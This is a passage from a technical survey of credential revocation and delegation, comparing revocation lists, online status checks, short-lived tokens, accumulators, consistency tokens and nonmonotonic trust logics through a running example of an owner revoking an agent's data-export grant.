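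For stolen keys, Rivest suggested a separate arrangement in which the owner signs a "suicide note" with the stolen key and sends it to one of a network of bureaus, which pass it on to each other. A bureau also issues dated "certificates of health", attesting that it has received no evidence since registration that the key has been lost or compromised. Verifiers then see only positive statements, but the bureau now has to infer from a lack of notices that the key is safe. If someone blocks the suicide note on its way to the bureaus, the bureaus will keep certifying the stolen key as healthy.

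### Revocation lists that help the requester

Rivest also criticized revocation lists for making negative statements. Li and Feigenbaum replied that a complete list gives positive information about every certificate it omits. SPKI uses revocation lists in this way.

An SPKI certificate may name a key that can sign revocation lists for it. The verifier ignores such a certificate unless it has a list that is signed by that key, covers the current time, and omits the certificate. Adding a list can therefore make a certificate usable but cannot make a usable one unusable. A certificate that names no such key is irrevocable, so O must provide for revocation when it signs M's credential at 09:00. Halpern and van der Meyden use this to show that a monotonic logic can represent SPKI's revocation. They wanted to avoid a nonmonotonic logic, which others had suggested, because it would be harder to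 understand and compute with.

Their result depends on SPKI's rule that two lists signed by the same key may not cover the same moment. Suppose O has signed a list covering 11:30 to 12:30 that omits M's credential. At noon O wants to sign another, covering 12:00 to 13:00, that includes it. SPKI forbids this because the lists overlap. If O issued the new list anyway, M could present the old one, and the answer would depend on which list the service received. Halpern and van der Meyden concede that conflicting lists may well occur in practice, and that neither the SPKI document nor their own paper settles what to do about them.

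If O obeys the restriction, the revocation cannot take effect until 12:30, so the exposure window is the time remaining on the current list. SPKI's monotonicity therefore depends on O's commitment not to change a revocation decision while a list is valid, and the list's signer determines how long that is.

Li and Feigenbaum's reading permits overlapping lists. O's noon list gives M's credential no later fresh time, but it doesn't contradict the 11:55 confirmation either. A service that applied only the acceptance test would therefore go on accepting M's requests until 12:25, even if it had the noon list. Li and Feigenbaum clearly don't intend this, because they also say that a verifier that knows of a revocation should remove the certificate from any chain it is using. A service that follows this advice starts refusing M's requests at noon, but it is no longer monotonic in credentials, because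 receiving the noon list makes it refuse a request it would otherwise have allowed.

### The set of statements changes too

*Policy-Directed Certificate Retrieval* (Gunter and Jim, 1998) describes the Query Certificate Manager (QCM), a system that automatically fetches the certificates a policy needs. QCM policies define sets, and carelessly combining sets whose members change can be dangerous.

*Semantics and correctness*, an account of the theory behind QCM, illustrates this with a school whose employees are defined as everyone at the school except the students. A student obtains a certificate of being a student and, after graduating, another of not being one. If the graduate presents both, the old certificate proves that the graduate belongs to the school and the new one proves that the graduate is not a student. The graduate then counts as an employee despite never having worked there.

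To prevent this, *Method for integrating online and offline cryptographic signatures and providing secure revocation* (Jim and Gunter, 2006) divides names and variables into positive and negative ones and sets rules for combining them. Jim and Gunter say that the resulting language is monotonic even though it can express revocation. Their earlier paper, *Generalized certificate revocation* (2000), argued for treating revocation data like other certificates. As Li and Feigenbaum describe that work, a QCM certificate about a positive set states that something belongs to it, while one about a negative set, such as a revocation list, states that something does not. A larger collection of certificates always supports more conclusions.

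Li and Feigenbaum accept this but reply that the collection changes with time. A certificate stating that M's credential is not on the revocation list is true at 11:55 and false at 12:01. To decide safely, the service has to discard its old collection and obtain a recent one, so QCM does not reduce how much information must be sent. Unless the certificate is dated and the service checks its age, M could save the 11:55 certificate and use it successfully at 13:00, much as the graduate reused the old student certificate.

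### When no confirmation arrives

A monotonic system can therefore withdraw authority, as long as that authority lapses without regular confirmation. This answers the logical objection, but a message from O, or from someone acting for O, must still reach the service at least every 30 minutes. M or W can carry that message. The exposure window also cannot shrink to zero, because even if the service checks each request with O, O may revoke the grant while its answer is on the way.

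The acceptance test refuses requests without a recent confirmation, so a fault at O, or an attacker who blocks its messages, can halt every export that depends on O's grants, including those that O still wants. Allowing such requests would in effect remove the recency requirement. W could then keep exporting until 17:00 by blocking the confirmations, despite the revocation. A service might use different rules for different actions, perhaps allowing the export of a monthly total without a recent confirmation but not the export of customer records.

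Individual revocation notices are harder to fit into this scheme. Li and Feigenbaum compare four arrangements: certificates that nobody can revoke, revocation lists, proofs that a single certificate is still valid, and notices sent out when an issuer revokes something. Only the notices have no monotonic reading. The statement "O revoked M's grant at 12:00" stays true permanently, but a service that relies on notices accepts requests when it has none. A service that misses a revocation list begins to refuse requests as its last fresh time grows old, whereas one that misses a notice keeps accepting them, and only the credential's expiry limits the exposure window.

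A service can act sooner by using notices alongside confirmations. If O's notice about M arrives at 12:01, the service can refuse M's requests from then on, although this gives up assertion monotonicity. If M blocks the notice, the last confirmation still becomes too old after 12:25.

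## How news of a revocation reaches the service that must refuse

When O revokes M's grant at noon, only O knows at first. The storage service can find out by downloading a list, asking O about one credential, receiving a message from O, or requiring M to present newer evidence. These routes differ in who must be reachable and when, which determines how long M keeps its access after the revocation when everything works, and what happens when something fails.

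### Lists that the service downloads

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file in which an issuer lists the credentials it has revoked, usually by serial number. O's credential for M would carry the address of O's list. The storage service downloads the list, looks for the credential's number and keeps its copy until the list expires. O must therefore publish a new list regularly, even when it has revoked nothing. M keeps its access until the service replaces the copy it held at noon, so the exposure window can be as long as one list's validity period. If the service can't get a replacement, it must either refuse everything that depends on the list or accept credentials it can no longer check.

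To check one credential against a revocation list, a service has to download the whole list. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found that an entry took 38 bytes on average. Half of the lists they collected were smaller than 900 bytes, but most certificates depended on larger ones. The list for the median certificate was 51 kB, and the largest list, Apple's, was 76 MB.

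The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has developed a more compact form called the Token Status List. The issuer gives each token a position in a long string of bits and changes the bit at that position when it revokes the token. At one bit each, a million tokens need 125 kB before compression, however many of them the issuer revokes. The issuer learns little from a download because the service fetches the whole string without disclosing which position it wants. Delays and failures have the same effects as with an ordinary list.

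*VERA* (2026), a preprint on agents that work across organizations, objects that such mechanisms revoke credentials rather than individual delegations. This is a serious limitation when certificates bind a name to a key, because revoking an agent's certificate would end its work under every grant it holds. It matters less when each credential carries a single grant, as O's credential for M does.

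### Asking about one credential

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier sends a certificate's serial number to the issuer's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" with a validity period. Liu and colleagues report that a typical exchange used less than 1 kB and often took less than 250 milliseconds. A verifier can reuse an answer until it expires. Answers were typically valid for days, longer than most revocation lists, so an OCSP check may leave a longer exposure window than a list does. The issuer also learns who is checking which certificate.

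In a variant called OCSP stapling, the holder fetches the answer and presents it with its certificate. The holder has to supply recent evidence, much as Rivest wanted, so the verifier doesn't need to contact anyone.

OAuth, the framework behind most requests to let an app use an account elsewhere, has separate standards for revoking a token and for checking one. An authorization server issues the tokens, and other services accept them. Under RFC 7009 (2013), the program that holds a token can ask the authorization server to invalidate it. M could use this to give back a token it no longer needs, but the standard gives O no equivalent way to request the revocation of M's token. It also doesn't define how the authorization server informs the services that accept the token. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a preprint on gateways between agents and tools, cites an unfinished IETF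 draft of February 2026 called Global Token Revocation. The draft would let another system, such as an employer's login service, request the revocation of all of a user's tokens. That request also goes to the authorization server, and news of the revocation must still reach the services that accept the tokens.

A service can check whether a token has been revoked through token introspection, defined in RFC 7662 (2015). It sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active and, if so, may include what it permits. If the service checks on every request, it learns of a revocation at the next request. Keeping each answer for a minute avoids most of the traffic, but the service may then accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

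*AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for agents. A gateway can verify the signed claims in a token without contacting the issuer, but before each action it also checks its current records for revocation and the number of calls the agent has left. These record checks work only if someone keeps the records up to date.

### Credentials that run out

If O gives M a credential that lasts five minutes and renews it on request, O can revoke M's authority by refusing the next renewal. M contacts O for each renewal, but the service doesn't need to contact anyone. The exposure window is at most five minutes. If O becomes unreachable, M loses its access within five minutes, whether or not O meant to revoke it. W depends on M's credential as well as its own, so M must pass each renewed credential to W.

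Several recent designs for agents use short-lived tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, suggest five-minute tokens as one option. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves revocation checks to its second version. AIP's evaluation ran on a single machine, so it doesn't show how well token renewal would work on an unreliable network.

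Subramanian and Sengupta propose another option, in which every token refers to its parent and the service checks the whole chain. O could then stop M and everyone below it by revoking a single token, but each further delegation adds a check. They consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases, but their paper contains no measurements.

### Notices sent by the issuer

O could also send the service a message as soon as it revokes M's grant. In *Certificate Revocation the Responsible Way*, Millen and Wright proposed sending notices to the "dependers" on each certificate, who would forward them to their own dependers. Forwarding suits delegation because M knows that W exists and O may not. But it relies on M, which might withhold the news of its own revocation. Millen and Wright called for research on how reliable and fast such a system would be.

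The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a current standard for messages of this kind. A transmitter sends signed event messages to subscribed receivers, either by pushing them or by letting the receivers collect them. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a user's session or a change in a credential. Under good conditions, the exposure window is only the time it takes to deliver and process the message.

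If a revocation notice is lost, M keeps access until 17:00, but the framework lets a receiver request a test event to check that the stream still works. A service could treat each test event as confirmation that it has missed no notices, and refuse requests once test events stop arriving. This is safe only if the transmitter delivers every earlier notice before the next test event. Otherwise the service may receive a test event and keep accepting M's requests because the revocation notice hasn't arrived.

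### Accumulators

Subramanian and Sengupta's third option is a cryptographic accumulator, a single number that represents a whole set of valid tokens. Each token holder also has a number, called a *witness*, that proves its token is in the set. Subramanian and Sengupta don't specify a construction, but *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) shows how one can work.

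Suppose M's credential has the prime 3, W's has 5 and an unrelated agent's has 7. O publishes g^(3·5·7) = g^105, where g is a fixed number and all calculations are modulo a large number whose factors only O knows. W's witness is g^(3·7) = g^21. The service raises the witness to the power 5, gets g^105 and accepts W's credential.

At noon O removes M's credential and publishes g^(5·7) = g^35. M would now need a number whose cube is g^35, and nobody knows a practical way to find one without the secret factors. W's old witness also stops working, because it still produces g^105. But W can square the old witness to get g^42 and divide by the new public value to get g^7, its new witness. W's credential is then valid again, but its export still fails because the chain runs through M.

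The published value stays a few hundred bytes long however many tokens there are, but every removal changes the witnesses of all the remaining holders. Subramanian and Sengupta would put the witness inside the token, so somebody would have to replace or update every remaining token after each removal. M's old witness also still matches an old published value, so the service needs a recent value, just as it would need a recent list.

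### Three mechanisms on the export example

Suppose W requests one export a minute, always on the half minute, from 09:00 to 17:00. O revokes M's grant at 12:00. The service might learn about M's status in one of these ways:

- It downloads O's list, which O publishes at 08:30 and every hour after that. Each list is valid for an hour.
- It asks O on every request and does not keep the answers.
- It accepts only five-minute credentials, which O issues to M at 08:58 and every five minutes after that.

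In the last two rows of the table, O instead becomes unreachable at 11:45 and stays unreachable, and the service refuses requests when it has no valid evidence.

| | Hourly list | Query on every request | Five-minute credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, queries or renewals in the day, without the revocation | 9 | 480 | 97 |
| Service refuses from | 12:30 | 12:00 | 12:03 |
| Exports allowed after the revocation | 30 | 0 | 3 |
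| With O unreachable from 11:45, service refuses from | 12:30 | 11:45 | 11:48 |
| Exports refused before noon because of the fault | 0 | 15 | 12 |

The hourly list needs few messages and tolerates short faults because the service uses a stored copy between updates, but this also makes revocations slow to take effect. Querying O's server applies a revocation immediately, unless an answer is already on its way when O revokes, but it makes every export depend on that server. With five-minute credentials, revocations take effect almost as quickly as with querying, using about a fifth of the messages.

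The choice matters more if the service accepts requests when it has no evidence. With lists or queries, an operator who wants to avoid interruptions can set the service to treat a missing answer as "not revoked". In the outage, W would then make 300 exports after noon. With five-minute credentials, the operator would have to let the service accept visibly expired credentials, which is much harder to mistake for a reasonable setting.

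### How browsers handled missing answers

Browser vendors made this choice about missing answers. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority (CA). The CA is the issuer, the website is the holder and the browser is the verifier. If a thief copies the website's private key, the CA can revoke the certificate, but this protects only users whose browsers receive notice of the revocation.

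ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes a test in which a proxy let web traffic through but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 showed no sign of a problem, Firefox 3.6 only removed the mark it gave sites with more thoroughly vetted certificates, and Chrome showed a warning that users were likely to ignore. An attacker on the user's wireless network could therefore block the checks and use a revoked certificate. An attacker close to the website usually couldn't block them, because the user's browser could still reach the certificate authority (CA). Browsers tolerated failed checks because otherwise an outage of a few hours at a large CA could have shut down much of the secure web.

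Liu and colleagues measured the whole process four years later. They collected more than five million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015. Over 8 percent of the unexpired certificates were revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw that exposed private keys. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1 percent. The researchers then ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. On the desktop, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when its status was unavailable. Stapling would have avoided many of these failures, but only about 3 percent of certificates were used exclusively on servers that supported it.

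Chrome instead received a selection of revocations from Google, called a CRLSet, which covered 0.35 percent of those that Liu and colleagues found.

### The web in 2025 and 2026

These results describe browsers of a decade ago. Since then CAs have largely withdrawn from online queries, while Firefox has made complete lists practical.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers set common rules for certificates, made OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). A CA must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. *SC-63*, the ballot's background document, gives three reasons for the change: OCSP requests expose people's browsing history, operators have frequent incidents, and a reliable worldwide service is disproportionately expensive.

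Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, since a CA may collect visitors' IP addresses by accident or under legal compulsion even if it doesn't want to keep them. Google Trust Services postponed its own withdrawal to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time to remove their dependence on OCSP (*October 2025*, 2025). HARICA, a Greek CA, also stopped putting an OCSP address in its certificates, then had to report an incident because its published policy still committed it to including one. In *Ballot SC104* (2026), the Forum made the field that can hold this address recommended rather than required, with no votes against.

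Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. Mozilla turned this on for all desktop users in version 137. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that the downloads average 300 kB a day, whereas the roughly 3,000 underlying revocation lists total 300 MB. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and searches it locally, so the check doesn't reveal which sites a user visits. Mozilla says Chrome's CRLSets contain about 1 percent of revocations (35,000 of four million). CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations, so a browser maker can't reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

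Firefox can now check for revoked certificates quickly and privately, but a revocation can still take more than a day and a half to reach it. The CA has up to 24 hours to publish a list, Firefox may wait another 12 hours for its next update, and processing adds to the delay.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the Forum decided to lower the maximum from 398 days to 47, again with no votes against. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the stages as 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. *Ballot SC081v3* calls it untenable to rely on revocation alone, and notes that revocation needs action from several parties, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably by themselves.

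The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* make revocation optional for the shortest-lived certificates, which since 15 March 2026 have been those valid for at most seven days. Let's Encrypt has offered 160-hour certificates to everyone since January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). This is close to ImperialViolet's 2011 proposal to issue certificates for a few days and simply stop renewing them. But the 160-hour certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that in July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

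Some of this experience applies to the storage service. Missing answers are as dangerous there as in a browser, and expiry is as dependable. The privacy objection is weaker because O has good reason to know who is exporting its data. O would also face a few hundred queries a day instead of billions. But lifetimes that count as short on the web are far too long here, since a 160-hour certificate lasts 20 times as long as M's working day.

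### Revocations that arrive after the data they protect

Suppose O revokes M's grant at 12:00 and adds customers' bank details to the sales data at 12:05. The service, still using the 11:30 list, lets M export everything at 12:10. Half an hour's extra access to the old figures may be tolerable, since M could have copied them all morning. The bank details are different, because O added them only after revoking M's grant. A shorter exposure window makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the new data can still reach the service before the revocation does.

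Pang, Cáceres and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar* (2019), a paper on the system that decides access for Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The problem can also arise between two permission changes. For example, Alice might remove Bob from a folder before Charlie moves new documents into it. If the system applies these changes in the wrong order, Bob can read the new documents.

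Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens called *zookies*:

1. Before an application saves new content, it asks Zanzibar whether the author may make the change. Zanzibar checks its latest data and returns a zookie, which contains a timestamp later than that of every earlier change of permission.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the content.
3. When someone asks to read that version, the application sends the zookie along with the question. Zanzibar then uses permissions at least as recent as the timestamp.

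The bank details would carry a timestamp of 12:05, so Zanzibar would have to take the noon revocation into account before deciding M's request. The timestamps come from Spanner, Google's global database. If one change finishes before another begins, Spanner always gives the second a later timestamp, even when they happen on different continents.

A zookie does not guarantee the latest permissions. M might still read the old figures for a short time, because their zookie dates from the morning and Zanzibar may use a slightly old copy of the permissions. The designers accept this because it usually lets a server answer from nearby data. Pang and colleagues report more than two trillion stored permissions and more than ten million requests a second. Over three years, 95 percent of responses took less than 10 milliseconds. When a check needed permissions from the last ten seconds, 95 percent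 of responses took less than about 60 milliseconds, because some of these checks had to go to a distant server.

O and the storage service don't share such a database, but O could get a similar effect by numbering its revocation lists. If the noon revocation first appears in list 17, O can attach "list 17 or later" to the bank details. The service then withholds the bank details until it receives that list or a later one, but continues to serve the older data.

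### When services must wait for one another

The storage service probably runs on several computers, or replicas, each of which receives messages in a different order. The CALM theorem describes which questions they can answer without waiting for one another. As *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2020) states it, a program can run consistently across several machines without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. "Consistently" means that the final result does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. "Coordination" means waiting to learn what other machines know, including whether any messages are still to come. Hellerstein proposed the theorem as a conjecture in 2010, and Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche proved a formal version in 2011.

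Whether a chain of grants leads from O to W is a monotonic question, so replicas that receive the credentials in different orders eventually agree on the answer. They can disagree if the check also requires that nobody has revoked a grant in the chain. A replica that receives W's request before the revocation notice allows the export, while one that receives the notice first refuses it. To prevent this, a replica would have to establish that no notice is on its way, which requires coordination.

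Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the same difficulty with garbage collection, in which a system deletes objects that nothing uses. The system can prove that an object is in use by finding one chain of references to it from a root, but to prove that the object is unused, it must know that no such chain exists on any machine. Deciding that W has lost all authority is the same kind of problem.

The theorem allows replicas to spread revocations without coordination. Each can keep a set of the revocations it has received and merge it with the others' sets, and eventually all will refuse M. But one of them may allow an export before the revocation reaches it, and merging the sets later does not undo that export. Dated confirmations of the kind Li and Feigenbaum propose avoid part of the problem, since a replica that holds O's 11:55 statement does not need to query the other replicas. However,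 the theorem does not cover a rule that refuses requests simply because time has passed, since its model has no clocks.

### Two administrators who revoke each other

Replicas most need to coordinate when revocations conflict. Suppose O has two administrators, Ines and Karl, each with the right to remove the other. Their offices lose contact. Ines uses her replica to revoke Karl's authority, and Karl uses his to revoke hers. When the connection returns, each replica receives a revocation from someone it no longer lists as an administrator. If both replicas ignore the revocations they receive, their records of who is in charge will permanently differ.

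A central server would settle this by accepting whichever revocation arrived first. Decentralized systems need a rule that gives every replica the same result from the same set of messages, regardless of the order of arrival:

| System | Rule |
|---|---|
| Matrix, a messaging network run by many independent servers | An administrator cannot remove or demote another of equal rank |
| Local-first/auth, a library for team software that works offline | The administrator who joined the team earlier stays |
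| p2panda, a toolkit for applications without servers | Both removals take effect |

Matrix prevents this conflict by letting administrators remove only those of lower rank, so if Karl's account is stolen, Ines can't remove him unless she outranks him. When administrators make other conflicting changes, Matrix first puts those that depend on one another in sequence, then orders the rest by the sender's rank, the stated time and finally an identifier derived from the message. Under the seniority rule, whoever steals the most senior administrator's key wins every dispute. If both removals count, a thief with Karl's key can always remove Ines even if she removes Karl, and the team may be left without any administrator.

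The replicas also can't tell whether two revocations happened at the same time. In these systems each message refers to earlier ones that its sender had seen, and two messages count as simultaneous if neither refers to the other, directly or indirectly. Karl can therefore receive Ines's revocation at 12:05 and then issue his own without referring to it, so the two count as simultaneous. A timestamp would not expose him, because he writes it himself. Under p2panda's rule his late revocation still removes Ines, but under the seniority rule it succeeds only if he joined before her.

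All of these rules give a final answer only once every message has arrived. Until then, Karl's replica still treats him as an administrator. He might meanwhile give a new worker the right to export data. p2panda cancels other actions that a removed administrator took at the same time as the removal, so the worker loses that right when the replicas reconnect. By then the worker may already have exported the data.

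## Logics in which new information can remove authority

Some policy languages are deliberately designed without assertion monotonicity. Their rules can depend on the absence of a fact, forbid an action, or use up a credential, so a request that was once allowed can later be denied. Their designers wanted this for everyday policies as much as for revocation.

### A policy that needs negation

Suppose a software company lets testers check code unless they helped write it. This is a case of *separation of duties*, which prevents one person from performing two tasks that should act as a check on each other. If Alice and Bob are both testers, but Alice helped write the code, only Bob may check it.

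No language with assertion monotonicity can express this policy in terms of those two facts. Given only the credential that makes Alice a tester, the verifier must answer "allow", because testers who are not developers may check the code. Adding the credential that makes her a developer must change the answer to "refuse", and assertion monotonicity rules out that change.

The company could instead issue a positive credential stating that Bob did not develop the code. Its own staff would have to verify this before signing, and stop confirming it if Bob joined the developers. *Shinren* (Dong and Dulay, 2010) gives the example of trusting all police officers except the bad ones. Without negation, this could require a separate policy for each good officer.

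### Excluding one role from another

RT, the family of role-based languages that Li, Mitchell and Winsborough analysed, normally has no negation. Czenko, Tran and colleagues, in *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications*, add one new kind of statement:

A.r ← B₁.r₁ ⊖ B₂.r₂

It gives role A.r to every member of B₁.r₁ who is not a member of B₂.r₂. The company's policy and staff records become:

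```
Company.verifycode ← Company.tester ⊖ Company.developer
Company.tester     ← Alice
Company.tester     ← Bob
Company.developer  ← Alice
```

Suppose the testers are Alice and Bob, and Alice is also a developer. Removing the developers from the testers leaves only Bob. Czenko and colleagues call this "negation-in-context" because the candidates come from the role on the left of ⊖, so a rule cannot admit everyone who is not a developer.

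The same operator can express a revocation. In the export example, O could write:

```
O.active    ← O.grantee ⊖ O.revoked
O.mayExport ← O.active
O.mayExport ← O.active.worker
O.grantee   ← M
M.worker    ← W
```

The third line admits anyone whom an active grantee has named as a worker. At 11:00 M is active, so M and W may both export. At noon O adds `O.revoked ← M`, which leaves O.active empty, so neither may export. If O had also granted the right to W directly, with `O.grantee ← W`, W would still be active and could still export. Both results are correct, and neither requires deleting a credential.

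Czenko and colleagues wanted negation for decisions by online communities. Suppose a community's coordinators must all approve a new coordinator. A rule can express "all approve" without listing the coordinators if it can express "nobody objects". In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol are coordinators, and Alice proposes D. Alice has blacklisted E, and Bob and Carol have both blacklisted F. Alice collects the candidates, {D}, and the objections, {E, F}, then removes from the candidates anyone who appears in the objections. D remains, so D can join.

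To give such rules an exact meaning, Czenko and colleagues translate them into a logic program and apply the *well-founded semantics*, under which a fact can be true, false or undefined. The method works as follows:

1. Add every fact that the rules derive from what is already known.
2. Find a set of undecided facts that no rule could derive even if the whole set were false, and mark them false.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Any remaining facts are undefined.

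In the company's case, step 1 establishes who the testers are and that Alice is a developer. No rule could make Bob a developer, so step 2 marks his membership in that role as false. In the next round, Bob gains the right to check the code. Two roles that include only each other cause no trouble, since step 2 marks everyone as a non-member of both.

### Priorities between conflicting rules

An exclusion always defeats the grant it applies to, but an owner may want to rank several sources that disagree. *A Nonmonotonic Delegation Logic with Prioritized Conflict Handling*, by Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, extends an earlier monotonic language with negation as failure, explicit negative statements and priorities. One intended policy authorizes a request if there is "no known revocation".

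A rule in their language has the form

⟨label⟩ conclusion **if** conditions

and the statement `overrides(a, b)` gives rules labelled *a* priority over conflicting rules labelled *b*. In their example, Alice lets anyone with good credit make transactions. She accepts reports of good credit from credit bureaus (label *good*), reports of bad credit from fraud experts (label *bad*), and either kind from Bob (label *trusted*). She gives *bad* priority over *good*, and *trusted* priority over both.

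| Customer | Reports | Deciding priority | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Bob reports good credit, and Carl, a fraud expert, reports bad credit | *trusted* over *bad* | good |
| Jack | A credit bureau reports good credit, and Carl reports bad credit | *bad* over *good* | bad |

A rule becomes a candidate when its conditions hold, and is refuted if a conflicting candidate has higher priority. A conclusion stands if at least one candidate for it is unrefuted and every candidate for a conflicting conclusion is refuted. Jack could make transactions before Carl's report but not after it. If Alice had not ranked *bad* and *good*, the two reports would have cancelled out, and she would have reached no conclusion about Jack.

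O could label its grants and revocations separately and give the revocations priority. Li and colleagues also mention ranking by recency, which would let O grant a right again after revoking it.

Priorities are harder to combine with delegation. Suppose Alice accepts Bob's word on a claim and lets him delegate that authority one step further. Bob delegates it to Carl but also denies the claim himself, giving his denial priority, and Carl then asserts the claim. The chain of delegation from Alice to Bob to Carl suggests that Alice should accept the claim, although Bob has blocked it. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding queries about who has delegated to whom. The storage service could therefore check whether O's policy permits W's export, but not whether M's delegation to W is still in force, which an administrator might well want to know after a revocation.

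### Permits, denials and precedence

Many widely used systems have both permit and deny rules, with a stated order of precedence. In Amazon's cloud services, an explicit denial in an applicable policy overrides any permission, and a request that no policy permits fails by default. XACML, a standard language for access policies, lets policy authors choose how to combine conflicting rules. Under "deny-overrides" a denial wins, under "permit-overrides" a permission wins, and under "first-applicable" the first matching rule determines the result.

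Li and colleagues describe a database model with a more elaborate order of precedence. Strong rules override weak ones, and between two weak rules the more specific one takes precedence, so a weak rule for researchers overrides a weak rule for all employees. Two conflicting strong rules make the policy inconsistent.

Suppose O permits M to export at 09:00 and denies it at noon, and both rules name M and the same action. The order of precedence determines whether the denial has any effect:

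| Precedence | Answer at 13:00 |
|---|---|
| Denial defeats permission | refuse |
| Permission defeats denial | allow |
| First matching rule decides | depends on the order of the rules |
| More specific rule wins | undecided |
| Most recent rule wins | refuse |

If permission overrides denial, O is no better off than with KeyNote. If denial overrides permission, O cannot restore M's right by signing a new permission without first removing the denial. This kind of denial applies to M and the action, not to a particular grant, so it would also block the same right if another owner of the data had independently given it to M.

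Li and colleagues consider any fixed order too limited, because there are reasons besides authority and specificity to prefer one rule to another. A fixed order is easier to understand, though, and the rule "denial wins" is enough for a plain revocation.

### Missing and unreliable evidence

All these systems need a rule for what to conclude when there is no negative evidence. Dong and Dulay criticize RT with negation for treating as false any fact it cannot derive. A rule that trusts anyone not known to be bad would then trust a stranger. Their own system, Shinren, lets policy authors choose a default for each kind of fact.

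Shinren represents the truth of a statement as a pair (x, y), where x measures the evidence for it and y the evidence against it. Each can be 0, ½ or 1, which gives nine values. For example, (1, 0) means reliably true, (½, 0) means true on weaker evidence, (0, 0) means unknown, and (1, 1) is a complete contradiction. Negation swaps the two numbers. "And" takes the lower x and the higher y. To pool evidence about a single statement, Shinren takes the higher x and the higher y. Suppose a video places a suspect at a crime scene, which gives (1, 0), and a friend provides an alibi, which gives (0, ½). The pooled value is (1, ½), meaning the suspect was probably there.

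In Dong and Dulay's main example, Alice buys goods online. She gives her rules priority levels, with 3 the highest. Shinren starts at level 3, checks distrust before trust at each level, and stops at the first rule whose value is more true than "unknown". Carol, a seller, offers an iPod for £80.

| Level | Rule | Value for Carol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Distrust sellers on Alice's blacklist | (0, 1), because no entry counts as false |
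| 2 | Trust any seller if the price is £20 or less | (0, 1) |
| 1 | Distrust sellers whom Bob does not recommend | (0, 0), because Alice cannot reach Bob and no answer counts as unknown |
| 1 | Trust established UK sellers with good feedback | (½, 0), because sellers can inflate their feedback |

Alice can therefore trust Carol, but only on weak evidence. If she had made "false" the default for Bob's recommendation, the third rule would have had the value (1, 0), and she could not have bought anything above £20 while Bob was unreachable.

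A rule for exports might require that O has granted the right and has not revoked it. Suppose the service has reliable evidence of the grant but no information about a revocation. If "revoked" is false by default, the rule has the value (1, 0) and the service allows the export. If "revoked" is unknown by default, the value is (0, 0) and the service refuses. In Shinren, this default is a line in the policy that O can read, whereas browser makers set theirs in code, where few users would have noticed it.

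### Credentials that are used up

Authority can also disappear through use. In ordinary logic, a proof may use the same premise any number of times. In *linear logic*, it must use each premise exactly once unless the premise is marked as reusable. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, apply this to credentials. They write

Γ; Δ ⊢ F

to mean that F follows from using each credential in Δ exactly once and those in Γ as often as needed.

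In one of their examples, Alice is away and wants to let Bob into her office once to borrow a book:

1. Alice signs C₀, which delegates to Bob the right to open her door. C₀ names a *ratifier*, a server that keeps count of its uses.
2. The door's computer sends Bob a challenge containing a fresh number. Bob signs C₁, a request to open the door that includes this number.
3. C₁ shows that Bob wants the door open, and C₀ lets his request count as Alice's. This proves C₁; C₀ ⊢ "Alice says open the door".
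4. Bob sends the proof to the ratifier, which records the use and signs an approval valid only for this proof.
5. The door's computer checks the proof, the signatures and the approval, and opens the door.

If Bob tries again, the challenge contains a new number. His old approval no longer fits, and the ratifier will not issue another.

The ratifier records the use only after Bob has finished his proof, because the search for a proof may try many dead ends and using up credentials on each attempt would waste them. When a proof depends on several consumable credentials, either all their ratifiers must approve or none may. Otherwise a customer might pay for a cinema ticket and find that no seats are left. Bowers and colleagues ensure all-or-none approval with a contract-signing protocol, in which n ratifiers exchange on the order of n³ messages.

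The same mechanism can enforce a *Chinese wall* policy, which prevents someone who has used one company's files from opening a competitor's. Using the credential for the first company consumes the credential for the second.

For revocation, a one-use credential limits the damage to one export, as single-use tokens for agents also do. But an unused credential remains valid, so if Alice changes her mind before Bob reaches her door, she must get the ratifier to refuse approval, which amounts to an online check.

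### A requester who hides evidence

Under a monotonic policy, a requester gains nothing by withholding a credential. If a policy instead excludes developers, Alice can present her tester credential, withhold her developer credential, and check her own code. The verifier must therefore find the disqualifying credential without her help.

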